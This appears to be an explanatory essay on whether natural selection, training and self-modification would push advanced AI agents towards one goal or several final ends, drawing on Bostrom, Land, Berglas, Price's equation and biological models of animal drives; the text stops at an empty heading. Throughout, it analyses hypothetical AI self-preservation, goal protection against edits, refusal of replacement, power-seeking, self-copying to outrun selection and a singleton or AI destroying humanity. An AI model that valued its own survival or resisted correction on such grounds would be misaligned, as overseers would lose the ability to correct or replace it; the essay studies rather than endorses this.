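# Does selection favour agents with several ends over agents with a single goal?

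## What would it mean for selection to favour an agent with several ends?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, an "agent" is a system that chooses actions in order to bring something about. Much writing on the long-term risks of such systems describes an agent with one goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, that does everything else as a means to that goal. A rival view holds that such agents would tend not to last. On this view, the agents that survive when agents compete, are trained by engineers, or rewrite their own code would value several things as ends in themselves, including their own survival and the growth of their abilities. Defenders of this view draw on biology and economics. Critics reply that selection would reduce any mixture of ends to one, or that it has little influence on what an agent ultimately wants. Much of the dispute depends on what the two sides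 mean by "end", "several" and "selection".

### Final and instrumental ends

A final end is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental end is something it pursues because it helps to reach another end. If someone saves money for a house, and wants the house only so that she can live near her children, the money and the house are instrumental ends and living near her children is the final end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put this distinction at the centre of the debate about AI, but the blog commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) reports finding no definition of a final goal in his book. It describes a final goal as one that everything else the agent does is tailored to achieving. This description fits agents with several ends badly, because their final ends continue to share control of behaviour and none is merely a means to another.

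Two theses from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) frame the debate. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a brilliant agent could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only goal. He allows some exceptions, such as a self-modifying mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a note that he is claiming logical possibility, and that giving a powerful agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

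The phrase "in principle" leaves open how likely each combination of intelligence and goal is. Jessica Taylor observes that an agent might exist, in the mathematical sense, for every such combination, while some combinations are far more natural and likely than others. She contrasts Bostrom's wording with a stronger version from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which holds that pursuing an odd goal adds no extra difficulty to the existence of an intelligent agent. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's, but also starts from which agents can exist. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* fully accepts the logical claim that such agents can exist, but disputes the empirical claim that arbitrary goals remain the plausible outcome after realistic training, competition and self-modification. Facts about selection bear only on the empirical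 claim, so Bostrom's thesis as he states it would still hold even if every paperclip maximiser lost every contest it entered.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent that wants to compute decimals of pi has a reason to stay switched on, because it can then compute more of them. Humans seem to value survival partly for its own sake. An artificial agent that did not would still protect itself under a fairly wide range of conditions.

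This makes an agent's final ends hard to infer from its behaviour. Suppose one agent wants only digits of pi, and another wants digits of pi and its own continued existence. Both guard their power supply. If an engineer offers to replace the running system with a faster one that will compute the same digits, the first agent should welcome the offer, while the second would lose something it values for its own sake. Self-protection is therefore weak evidence that survival is one of an agent's final ends.

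### When a mixture behaves like a single goal

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The agent picks whichever outcome has the highest number among those it can reach. A single function can depend on several ends. For example, an agent that gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4 maximises the function 0.6A + 0.4B. So even a sound argument that rational agents maximise a single utility function does not establish how many final ends they have.

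A more awkward problem is that an agent with a weighted mixture of ends can act exactly like an agent with a single goal. For example, an agent might have 100 interchangeable units of a resource, each of which it can turn into one unit of A or one unit of B.

| What the agent maximises | Units to A | Units to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| 0.6A + 0.4B | 100 | 0 |
| √A + √B | 50 | 50 |

In the second row, each unit moved from A to B, from the first to the last, loses 0.6 and gains 0.4. The agent therefore spends nothing on B, and an observer of this choice could not tell it from an agent that had never cared about B. The weight on B can still matter if the rate of conversion changes. If a new technique made two units of B from each unit of resource, a unit spent on B would be worth 0.8, and the agent would move all 100 across. But at any given rate, the agent spends everything on one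 end unless the two are exactly tied.

The third row differs because returns diminish. The first unit of B adds 1 to the total, while the hundredth unit of A adds only about 0.05. The agent shifts resources until the next unit would add the same amount to the total whether it went to A or B, which happens at 50 each. This gives a total of about 14.1, compared with 10 for putting everything into A. With unequal weights, the agent now divides its resources unevenly but still pursues both ends: maximising 0.6√A + 0.4√B gives roughly 69 to A and 31 to B.

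Ends can also share control by governing behaviour in different situations. Or the agent may have no fixed rate for trading one end against another. It might accept a change only if the change serves one end without harming the other. If its resources were split 70/30 between two ends, it would keep that split, and it would also keep a 20/80 split if it started there, so its choices reveal no common scale for ranking the two splits. Outside these three cases, "a mix of final ends" describes the formula but makes no difference to how the agent divides its resources.

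We also can't safely infer that an agent has several ends because it divides its resources. A bicycle maker who cares only about finished bicycles still divides his budget between frames and wheels. A split shows several ends only if neither part is a means to something further.

### What selection requires

A selection pressure is a systematic link between a trait and how far its bearers persist, spread or gain influence. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection, which Hendrycks (2023) applies to AI agents in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Individuals must vary, later individuals must tend to resemble earlier ones, and different variants must propagate at different rates. Hendrycks points out that the second condition, a broad form of inheritance, doesn't require reproduction, because imitating or reusing a design is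 enough. So for selection to act on final ends, agents must differ in their final ends, their successors must tend to keep those ends, and the differences must affect how the agents fare.

Fitness measures how well a variant fares, and the agent itself need not pursue it. Fitness can include mere survival. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines an individual's fitness over a time step as births minus deaths plus one, so an individual that survives without offspring scores 1 and one that dies without offspring scores 0. This definition suits software, which may run for years without anyone copying it.

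The geneticist George Price found a general way to write down the change in a trait's average. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, simplified a little, it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of the trait in each parent, z̄ is its average, and w is fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The change in the average trait value equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is the part due to selection, plus the average change from parent to offspring, weighted by fitness. The covariance is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. Gardner shows that it equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from the trait. If the variance or the slope is zero, there is no selection on the trait.

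In an invented example, half of a population of agents value survival as a final end (z = 1) and half do not (z = 0). The first half leave 1.2 successors each and the second half 0.8. The variance in z is 0.25 and the slope of successor number on z is 0.4, so the covariance is 0.1, and the share of agents with the end rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If a quarter of the successors of survival-valuing agents lose the end, perhaps because an engineer edits it out, the transmission term is −0.15 and the share instead falls from 50 to 45 per cent, even though selection still favours the end.

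Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and can't be used to predict anything without further assumptions. Nothing in it implies that valuing survival for its own sake goes with higher fitness. If agents that value survival only as a means do equally well, the covariance is zero. Anyone who claims that selection favours several ends has to show why having them would go with higher fitness.

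### A mixed population and a mixed agent

A population can also divide its effort between two goals on average even if each agent pursues only one. If 50 agents devote all their effort to A and 50 devote all theirs to B, the average share going to A is one half, just as it would be if all 100 agents split their effort evenly. Evidence that competition preserves variety among agents therefore doesn't by itself show that it produces agents with several ends.

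The difference can decide who survives, as a model in Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, makes plain. Each individual chooses action *a* or action *b*. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two, the same one for everybody, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage inherits a probability *f* of choosing *a*. If *a* is the right choice with probability *p*, and a right choice yields *m* offspring, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation is

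log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when *f* equals *p*. When *a* succeeds seven times in ten, the best lineage sends 70 per cent of its members to *a* and 30 per cent to *b*. A lineage that always chooses *a* grows faster in most generations and dies out the first time *b* is right. A population made up only of pure *a* and pure *b* lineages loses one of them in the first generation and the other as soon as the environment switches.

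Selection here favours a mixture of behaviours within the lineage, but each individual takes a single action, and the model doesn't require any of them to have two final ends. The result also depends on individuals facing the same random conditions. If the environment were drawn separately for each individual, a large lineage would grow fastest by always choosing *a*.

### Three processes that go by the name of selection

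In the first process, whole agents differ, and some persist or multiply more than others. The traits this favours depend on who or what does the selecting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI systems succeed by satisfying their users, which should make them submissive and flattering, with no desire for domination. By contrast, Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armed forces to reward agents that deceive and seek power.

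Training is a second process. In gradient descent, the usual method, a program works out which small changes to a network's parameters would improve its score, makes them, and repeats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this the most salient selection pressure in the making of today's most powerful systems. But training adjusts one agent step by step, so no rival agent has to die. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a common mathematical form for the two processes. In a population, the Price equation's covariance term is the spread of the parameters multiplied by the slope of fitness on them. As the population narrows to a single point, the slope becomes the gradient that the training program follows. The shared form describes how parameters change and does not imply that a network in training is a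 population of competing agents.

Competition may still occur inside the network. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) distinguishes variation and selection within one system from evolution acting on variants of the whole system, and suggests that large networks trained by gradient descent undergo the first kind. If so, the competitors are parts of one agent, and several of them might survive together.

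In the third process, an agent chooses to rewrite itself. A deliberate agent judges a proposed change by its current ends, regardless of how the change would affect its fitness. Lo and Zhao model a similar process, in which agents generate variants of themselves, score them, and keep the best. When the score measures the wrong thing, searching through more variants only leads the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection on actual outcomes can correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

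Real cases may combine the processes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide which designs get computing power. In the Price equation, the humans' decisions enter through the covariance term and the redesigns through the transmission term, which can be large and strongly directed. Harris proves that, without further assumptions, fitness need not rise in such a system.

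### Two kinds of stability

A trait is evolutionarily stable if rare alternatives cannot displace it once it is common. (Harris's term "evolutionarily stable distribution" instead means a balance between selection and mutation.) A set of ends is reflectively stable if an agent able to rewrite itself would choose to keep it. The main argument for reflective stability is goal preservation. Bostrom reasons that an agent's present goals are more likely to be achieved if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them. There are exceptions, such as when changing its goals would win the trust of partners.

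Goal preservation protects whatever ends an agent already has, one or several, but it doesn't protect the agent from competitors. An agent devoted to computing digits of pi might refuse every edit to its goal and still lose its computers to rivals that put more into growth. Conversely, agents with a particular mixture of ends could hold out against every rare competitor, even though each of them would settle on something simpler if it could rewrite itself.

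Competition might also end with a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival can displace. Evolutionary stability would not apply to it because there would be no population, and a single goal could last simply because its owner won early and chose to keep it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the crux, and replies that a singleton would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its descendants. If those descendants can vary and spread, they form a population, and evolutionary stability applies again.

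## How do people argue from natural selection to the final ends of AI?

Four writers have argued from natural selection to conclusions about the final ends of advanced AI. They all doubt that a highly intelligent machine would devote itself to making paperclips forever, but they disagree about what it would pursue instead. Two of them think it would pursue its own existence, so there are three main arguments.

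### Land's argument from nature

The philosopher Nick Land makes the most sweeping claim, in a blog post called "Against Orthogonality". He objects to the idea that values stand outside intelligence and direct it. He starts from a list of drives drawn up by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any goal would give an AI system reasons to preserve itself, use resources efficiently, acquire more of them and be creative. Bostrom later proposed a similar list of convergent means. For Omohundro and Bostrom the drives serve some further goal, whereas Land thinks there is no further goal for them to serve. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes the central passage, where "terminal" has the sense of "final". The argument runs:

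1. Almost any terminal goal requires an agent to pursue the Omohundro drives.
2. "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value."
3. To look outside nature for purposes is incompatible with science and has no prospect of success.
4. So the Omohundro drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes".

Hypertrophy is overgrowth, as when a muscle enlarges with use. Pollack finds the first premise irrefutable and thinks the second may be true. He writes that, on a purely naturalist view, altruism, loyalty and love feel like ends in themselves, but people have them because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. He calls the third premise a statement of faith because Land can believe, but can't know, that nothing outside nature supplies a purpose.

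The conclusion does not follow from the three premises, because it is about which terminal values exist and the second premise is only about where they come from. If parental love began as something useful and parents now love their children for their own sake, then nature has produced a terminal value that is not on Omohundro's list. Taken at face value, Land's premise describes a process that could keep adding new final ends indefinitely.

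Land ranks the drive to improve intelligence above the others. He argues that an intelligence which uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that works towards anything else, so this drive becomes the chief one and absorbs the rest. He supports this ranking with a thought experiment about a pill that would greatly increase a person's intelligence but might also change his values. The person can't foresee the changes, because only someone who had taken the pill could think them through. Land reasons that refusing the pill means trusting something above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, and he thinks this position contradicts itself and will lose in practice.

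The choice is less stark than he makes it. The person offered the pill could look for a slower method and check its effects along the way, or could first work out which values to keep. And someone who takes the pill to serve their present values better is still treating intelligence as a means.

### The cost of a narrow goal

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* builds on Land but claims less. Besides the possibility of a brilliant paperclip maximiser, it concedes that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it. Its case concerns only what is likely among agents that compete and improve themselves in rich environments. Close to the essay's own terms, the reasoning is:

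1. A reflective agent's goal is part of its learned model of the world and does not sit in a locked vault outside its thinking.
2. To keep a "semantically thin" goal such as paperclips, the agent must hold the concept together while its world-model changes, go on treating the goal as terminal after discovering its accidental origin, and resist modifications that would make its motives more adaptive.
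3. This work is a tax, and rivals that optimise directly for general capability don't pay it.
4. A claw is an advantage in one niche, but intelligence is an advantage across niches.
5. So agents whose goals run through intelligence, open options and better world-models have a systematic advantage over agents whose goals do not.

An agent's world-model is its working picture of what things exist and how those things behave. The everyday concept of a paperclip is precise enough for ordering a box of them. But an agent whose world-model described matter in terms of some future physics, and which meant to rearrange whole planets, would have to decide which arrangements of matter counted as paperclips. For example, it would have to decide whether to count a clip too small to hold paper. It would have to translate the concept again each time its physics changed.

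The essay does not estimate the size of this disadvantage, which could be very small. The agent could do its science in whatever concepts worked best and consult the definition of a paperclip only when it had to choose between plans. Its rivals would have to translate too. An agent that values intelligence for its own sake must decide what counts as more intelligence whenever its theory of intelligence changes. It would also face awkward cases, such as whether two copies of a mind amount to more intelligence than one.

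The essay lists five findings that would count against its view:

- Increasingly capable models perfectly preserve their literal training targets through major changes of world-model.
- Self-modifying systems protect arbitrary inherited goals and don't drift towards a general expansion of their options.
- In complex environments, agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets.
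- Reflection does not tend to unsettle parochial goals, in humans or in AI systems.
- A singleton locks in a thin goal before any selection can act on it. (This would make the view much less comforting even if it held in the long run.)

The most direct test of the selection argument would be a contest between agents that seek intelligence and agents with narrow goals. For the test to be fair, the narrow agents would have to be free to build up their intelligence as a means to their goals, as a clever paperclip maximiser would. If they lost only because they were bad at acquiring capabilities, we would learn nothing about their final ends. The finding about training targets is weak evidence for the essay, because a model whose goals drifted at random would also fail to preserve its target, without coming any closer to valuing intelligence. One sympathetic commenter admitted having trouble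 making the essay's prediction concrete enough to bet on.

### Existence as the only goal

Berglas (2014), in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, goes further than Land in one respect, because he reduces the list of real goals to a single entry. He calls it the "super goal". His argument is:

1. AI systems need hardware in order to exist, and they compete for it.
2. Suppose there are several paperclip-making superintelligences, and a random event or a programming error makes one of them lose that goal. It reverts to "the intrinsic goal of existing".
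3. Without the overhead of making useless paperclips, it becomes better at existing than the others and eventually displaces them.
4. Nothing pushes a system back the other way. Giving an AI an initial goal is like balancing a pencil on its point, and a pencil that has fallen over does not stand up again.
5. So there is one super goal, which is to exist. All other goals serve it, or are errors that selection will probably correct.

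Berglas thinks that making paperclips helps the machine survive while people control it, because its owners would otherwise turn it off. An apple tree similarly gets people to look after it by producing juicy apples. Paperclips become a drain on the machine's resources only once people have lost control. The size of the drain depends on when the machine makes them, since a patient paperclip maximiser could put off production until it had beaten its rivals.

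The second step is the weakest. A single-goal paperclip maximiser protects itself only in order to make paperclips. If an error deletes that goal, the agent has no reason left to protect itself or do anything else. The survivor that Berglas describes could arise only if the error replaced the old final end with a new one, or if the agent already valued its own existence as a final end. In the latter case, it had two final ends before the error, paperclips and its own existence. So the argument applies most naturally to agents with several ends, and it predicts that they will end up with only one.

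It is also unclear what has to survive. Berglas points out that when an AI system reprograms itself, the previous version stops running, so for that version self-improvement is a kind of suicide. He still expects systems that improve themselves to displace those that don't, and he compares what persists to a line of genes. But then an agent that valued its own continued existence above everything might refuse to reprogram itself and lose to one that accepted being replaced.

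Berglas also imagines three systems, Alice, Bob and Carol, that exchange improved components until they are essentially one system running on five computers. If Alice then keeps a new component to herself, they begin to separate again. He concludes that it probably makes no sense to count distinct systems in such a world. An agent there that wanted only to survive would have to keep revising its idea of what counted as its own survival, just as a paperclip maximiser would have to keep revising its idea of a paperclip.

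Freestone defends a similar conclusion without the story about an error. He holds that self-perpetuation comes first because an entity can have it without any other goal, while nothing can pursue another goal for long without it. He admits that it is a tautology that things which fail to perpetuate themselves tend to vanish. But it does not follow that self-perpetuation is what the entity ultimately wants, just as breathing is not the purpose of a pianist's music even though she has to breathe to play and could breathe without playing.

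Freestone's own example is of bacteria that live in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which gives them sugar and uses their light as camouflage. Each bacterium releases signalling molecules. In open water the molecules drift away, but inside the crowded organ they build up until the bacteria detect them and switch on the genes for producing light. This mechanism exists because it helped earlier bacteria to persist, yet no bacterium aims at persisting. Freestone accepts this, since he regards all goals as to some extent illusions. But a thesis about why behaviour exists can't settle what an artificial agent with an explicit goal will pursue for its own sake.

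He also lists cases in which living things fail at self-perpetuation. Predators often eat too many of their prey and then decline, and a new strain of parasite can be virulent enough to wipe out its host and die with it. He imagines an AI system that destroys humanity and then shuts down because nobody is left to run the power stations. These cases are compatible with the tautology, since those that fail do vanish. They also show that a powerful agent can do a great deal before selection removes it.

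### When would a means become an end?

Selection can't favour wanting power for its own sake if agents that seek power only as a means do equally well. So anyone who expects instrumental drives to become final has to identify a difference in behaviour between the two kinds of agent that affects their success.

Land's second premise seems to supply one only because it uses "instrumental" in two senses, which suggests that nature has turned means into ends many times. A taste for sugar was instrumental in the sense that it helped our ancestors to survive and have children. But they didn't first want descendants, work out that sugar would help, and only later come to like it for itself. They liked it for itself from the beginning. Evolution gave animals ends that promoted their fitness, which differs from an agent coming to value what it used to pursue as a means. Only that change in an agent's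 values would turn a paperclip maximiser into a lover of power.

Among agents with limited powers of reasoning, selection might well favour those that value survival for its own sake. An agent that protects itself only as a means must see, each time a danger comes up, that survival serves its goal, and sometimes it will miss the connection or find it too late. An agent that simply wants to survive can skip that step. But any advantage this gives should shrink as agents get better at reasoning, and all three arguments are about agents that reason extremely well.

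*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* acknowledges the standard reply that a paperclip maximiser can do science and hoard computing power "for now". It answers that competition tests not only whether an agent can pursue a useful subgoal once, but also whether its whole system of motives holds up under reflection, changes of world-model and unforeseen dangers. Agents with a single goal and agents with several ends might differ in this respect. For example, an agent that gathered only the capabilities it could see a use for might gather too few. But a paperclip maximiser that knew how little it could foresee would build up spare capability for that reason, so the essay still has to show that it would build up less than its rivals.

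Valuing a means for its own sake also has drawbacks. A miser keeps hoarding money even when spending it would save his life. An agent that values its present form of existence may turn down a replacement that would do its work better. Whether the shortcut is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the means stops being useful, and none of the three arguments includes an estimate of this.

Even where selection favours the change, it needs variation and time. A commenter on Berglas's post compared an AI that had crossed the universe before we met it with one that engineers had just built. We could assume that some kind of selection had shaped the traveller, but the new one would have no such history, so its goals could be almost anything. Another commenter pointed out that engineers could build a system whose goal was to do one task and then shut down. Selection might eventually remove such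 systems, but until then it would not give them a hidden desire to exist. In reply to such doubts, one reader suggested that an AI might speed up selection by releasing many slightly different copies of itself, or by testing variants in simulation first.

The boldest defence of Land is that the distinction between means and ends breaks down when intelligence grows far enough. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* compares this to a motor eventually becoming the steering wheel. On one reading, the claim is about how minds work. Real neural networks are untidy, and may have no separate part that stores a final goal while the rest works out how to reach it. Capacities that began as aids to some goal might come to steer the whole system. This could happen, but it depends on how a particular system works, and selection alone does not show that it will. Nor does untidiness show that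 the system would be steered towards intelligence above everything else.

On another reading, the distinction stops mattering because the agent spends all its time on the means. A paperclip maximiser would look exactly like an agent that valued growth, but only as long as growth was a better use of its resources than making paperclips. Another commenter on Berglas's post imagined a paperclip maximiser that had turned all the matter within reach into paperclips, except its own hardware, and asked what it would do next. An agent that wanted only paperclips would have a reason to convert itself, while one that valued its own existence would have a reason to stop, even if the two had behaved identically until then.

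The defence also makes Land's conclusion harder to support. His claim that the drives are the only real final ends depends on a distinction between final ends and means. If that distinction disappears in advanced minds, calling intelligence their final end is no more accurate than calling it their means.

### Which ends would be left?

The three survivors can choose differently. Suppose an AI system could install an upgrade that would double its intelligence but has a one in ten chance of destroying it. An agent that values only intelligence, and counts its destruction as zero, expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times its present level, so it installs the upgrade. An agent that values only its survival refuses. The choice of an agent that values both depends on how much weight it gives each. If survival has a weight of s and intelligence a weight of 1 − s, and the agent scores its present state as 1 on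 each, installing is worth 1.8 − 0.9s and refusing is worth 1, so it installs the upgrade unless survival has more than about 89 per cent of the weight.

Which of these agents lasts longest depends on how dangerous it is to fall behind. If rivals rarely attack slower systems, the cautious agent outlives the others. If they destroy slower systems more than one time in ten, refusing the upgrade is riskier than installing it, so an agent that wanted only to survive would install it too. All three would then act alike, and selection would favour none of them over the others. So when competition is fierce enough to favour the growth of intelligence, valuing intelligence for itself may make no difference to whether an agent survives.

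Ants are a counterexample to the premise that intelligence is the general route to success. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* pointed out that ants evolve slowly but are enormously successful because they fit their particular environments. Small software agents could copy themselves with very few resources and take useful mechanisms from competitors far more reliably than DNA allows. The commenter suggested that a world with such agents might favour huge numbers of simple, quickly mutating ones, which would beat very clever agents by being fast, numerous and varied.

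The essay's author agreed about the ants but replied that they are not competing with us to rule the future, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This is a reasonable answer if success means control over everything else, but the essay claims a Darwinian advantage, which means persisting and multiplying. Humans and ants both persist, despite their very different intelligence, because they mostly do not compete for the same things. The reply would support the general claim only if clever agents had both the ability to destroy the simple agents' niches and a reason to do it.

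None of the three arguments gives much support to a lasting mixture of ends. Land lists several drives but ranks improving intelligence above the others. If efficiency, resources and self-preservation matter because they make more intelligence possible, his agent has one final end and several means. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* likewise names intelligence optimisation as the ultimate attractor, if there is one. Berglas expects selection to remove every end that does not serve existence. The reasoning that the essay and Berglas use against paperclips as a final end would also count against a second or third final end, if pursuing it used effort that a rival could save.

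The essay's evidence from human beings favours a mixture of ends more than its conclusion does. It cites the Large Hadron Collider, Antarctic expeditions and people who ruin their lives over chess, and argues that general intelligence extends simple evolved drives, such as status and exploration, into new pursuits. It also acknowledges that people still care about dinner and flirting. If growing intelligence has this effect, old ends persist alongside new ones, and some of the new ones, such as an obsession with chess, do little to increase intelligence. However, humans are only one species, and their recent pursuits have had little time to undergo selection.

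Some comments on Berglas's post come closer to a positive case for several ends. According to one, selection may make survival a minimum requirement without making it an agent's only end, as human behaviour shows. Another points to people who sacrifice themselves for strangers or choose celibacy. It adds that if "survival" covers everything from raising children to seeking eternal life in heaven, we can no longer predict what an AI would do from the claim that all values serve survival. Berglas replied that such behaviour is rare, and linked art to creativity, which does help survival. A minimum requirement of survival is compatible with many final ends if the extra ends barely hinder survival or if competition is mild.

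A further comment describes an AI system that values making paperclips now, being able to make them later, and having many different kinds of paperclip. Its author suspected that variety would help the system survive in a changing world. A critic replied that a paperclip maximiser needs no value except paperclips. If it can see that keeping a variety of designs, or even behaving exactly like the mixed agent, would lead to more paperclips, it will do so without changing its goal. (Agents might also choose a mixed goal as part of a bargain, but that would not need natural selection.) The critic's reply holds as long as the single-goal agent can see which behaviour will lead to more paperclips. When it can't, it may scrap a design that seems useless but turns out to be essential, which an agent that likes variety for its own sake would have kept.

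## Why do animals have many drives and not one drive to reproduce?

Natural selection has one measure of success, fitness, but animals seek food, water, warmth, safety and mates, and many also care for their young. Anyone who expects selection to leave AI systems with several final ends can cite these drives as a precedent. The strength of that precedent depends on why animals have so many drives and whether the same causes would act on an artificial agent.

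Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why a rational animal doesn't simply want offspring and treat food as a means to having them. They set money aside, since people want it for what it buys, but they think people desire food, sex and a comfortable temperature for themselves. As evidence they cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose while birth rates fell. If people valued other goods only as means to having children, we might expect richer people to have more children. (Parents may also choose a smaller family to give each child a better start, so the evidence isn't conclusive.)

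### Too few offspring to learn from

An animal that wanted only offspring would have to learn which actions lead to them, and it could learn very little from its own life. In a population of constant size, each couple has two offspring on average. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives an example of how unreliable it is to learn from so few. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has these odds reversed. An individual with no inherited preference tries each option once and commits to whichever did better, choosing at random if they tie. It settles on A, the better option, only two times in three.

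Since A averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3, this individual can expect 14/9, or about 1.56. One that inherits a liking for A always chooses A and can expect about 1.67. Over ten generations, this small difference would about double the second type's numbers relative to the first. The inherited liking reflects the results of many ancestors' lives, which no individual could observe for itself.

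Robson and Robalino also explain why selection leaves anything for the individual to decide. In their foraging model, an animal divides its time among several foods and chooses where to look for each. Each food's contribution to fitness stays the same for many generations, so selection can build it into the animal's tastes. Food locations change from season to season, too fast for selection to build them in, but the animal can see them. The animal does best if it inherits tastes that match the foods' contributions to fitness and decides for itself where to look. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) reached the related result that individuals with a suitable utility function can adapt quickly to unknown odds by following a simple rule of thumb, without forming beliefs about probabilities. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological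 Basis*, Vromen (2003) objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas and distinctions from other work on evolution.

### When it pays to value eating for itself

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give the most exact account of when selection favours an intermediate end. In their model, an animal makes one decision, whether to accept an option such as a chance to eat. It survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses. It knows neither probability, but it receives a signal about each and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. Selection favours an intermediate end in this model because the shared rule prevents the animal from allowing for some signals being more reliable than others.

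The animal gets a utility of 1 from success and a utility of y from the act of eating. If δ is its estimate of p minus its estimate of q, it eats when

y + δ > 0.

When y is zero, the animal eats only as a means to success. When y is positive, eating is also an end. The value of y that gives the best chance of success satisfies

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0.

The animal should be undecided exactly when eating and refusing are equally good on average. It should value success alone only if its own estimates already make it undecided in exactly those cases.

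One of their examples shows how this can fail. Suppose p is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the animal observes it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1, which it takes at face value. When its two estimates are equal, p averages 1/2, so eating is better by 1/6 on average. An animal that wanted only success would therefore refuse food too often, and the best value of y is 1/3.

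The same numbers give the success rates of four kinds of animal:

| | Values success only | Also values eating (y = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the random signal about refusing | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Knows the true chance after refusing | 55.6% | 50.0% |

A taste for eating helps the ignorant animal a little. It harms the informed animal more than it helps the ignorant one, because it makes the informed animal eat every time, however dangerous the meal. Samuelson and Swinkels show more generally that an agent that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of its world would do strictly better by maximising its expected number of descendants than by putting any weight on things like eating and sex.

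Rayo and Robson reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an individual had all the relevant information, including what generations of selection had built into its ancestors, it would do best to want only offspring. If it lacks that inherited information, the simplest of the best utility functions in their model adds a term for the individual's own actions to the term for offspring. Reproduction is then one of several ends. The individual would give up some of the offspring it expects in exchange for more food, and it would do better by this trade because its expectations rest on incomplete information.

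According to Samuelson and Swinkels, an action needs a utility of its own only to correct the agent's misjudgement of it, and only where the agent is close to undecided. An activity's value to fitness therefore doesn't determine whether animals come to like it for itself. Courtship need not be pleasant in itself if an animal likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it. But no individual could work out by trial and error how nutrients affect healthy births. A liking for carrots can spread through a population without any animal understanding vitamin A, whereas a brain with built-in knowledge of nutrition would take far more trial and error to evolve.

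They explain the fear of snakes in the same way. Suppose that each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise has no noticeable effect, while a meal of poisonous mushrooms kills 2 people in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. The mushrooms are more dangerous, but someone who eats them almost always survives and learns to avoid them. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning, and after about 700 crossings has an even chance of being dead. Selection is therefore more likely to favour a stubborn fear of snakes, which persists even when people hear that a particular snake is harmless.

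In the model, the strongest argument for self-preservation as a final end is that no animal can learn from its own death. An artificial agent might avoid this problem if its many copies shared their records, since the survivors could learn from the copies that failed.

The best strength for a drive can also vary with the situation. A hunter may know a lot about how dangerous hunting is this week, but very little about whether there will be a famine next year. Samuelson and Swinkels reason that his appetite should therefore push him harder towards a steak in front of him than towards one he has yet to catch. Selection could achieve this by making him feel worse when he leaves an available steak uneaten. This creates inner conflict. A dieter who is sure she would order the salad may still avoid the steakhouse, because sitting near the steak would be unpleasant. Ends shaped this way need not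 have fixed weights.

### Needs that have a best level

Ignorance may explain why an animal likes eating, but not why it stops. The body needs many things in the right amount, and too much does harm as well as too little. An animal that drank without limit would dilute the salt in its blood until it died. Each drive therefore has to weaken as the body approaches the right level, which leaves time for other drives. Rayo and Robson mention that a cold drink is pleasant when the body is too warm and a hot one when it is too cold. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, point to separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain.

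Suppose an animal is four units short of food and three units short of water, and the harm from each shortage is the square of its size. An hour of eating or drinking makes up one unit. Eating first reduces the harm by 7 (from 16 to 9), and drinking first reduces it by 5 (from 9 to 4), so the animal eats. After that the two shortages are equal, and it does best to alternate, because eating and drinking also have diminishing returns.

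However, an animal that wanted only offspring, and understood its own body, would eat and drink in the same proportions as one with separate drives for food and water, because it would need both to reproduce. Animals must attend to many things to regulate their bodies, but they value them for themselves because they don't understand how those things lead to offspring. Software has no blood to keep at the right concentration, but an AI system that managed its own hardware would have to keep temperature and voltage within limits. Engineers can also deliberately give an artificial agent bodily needs.

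### Several imperfect guides

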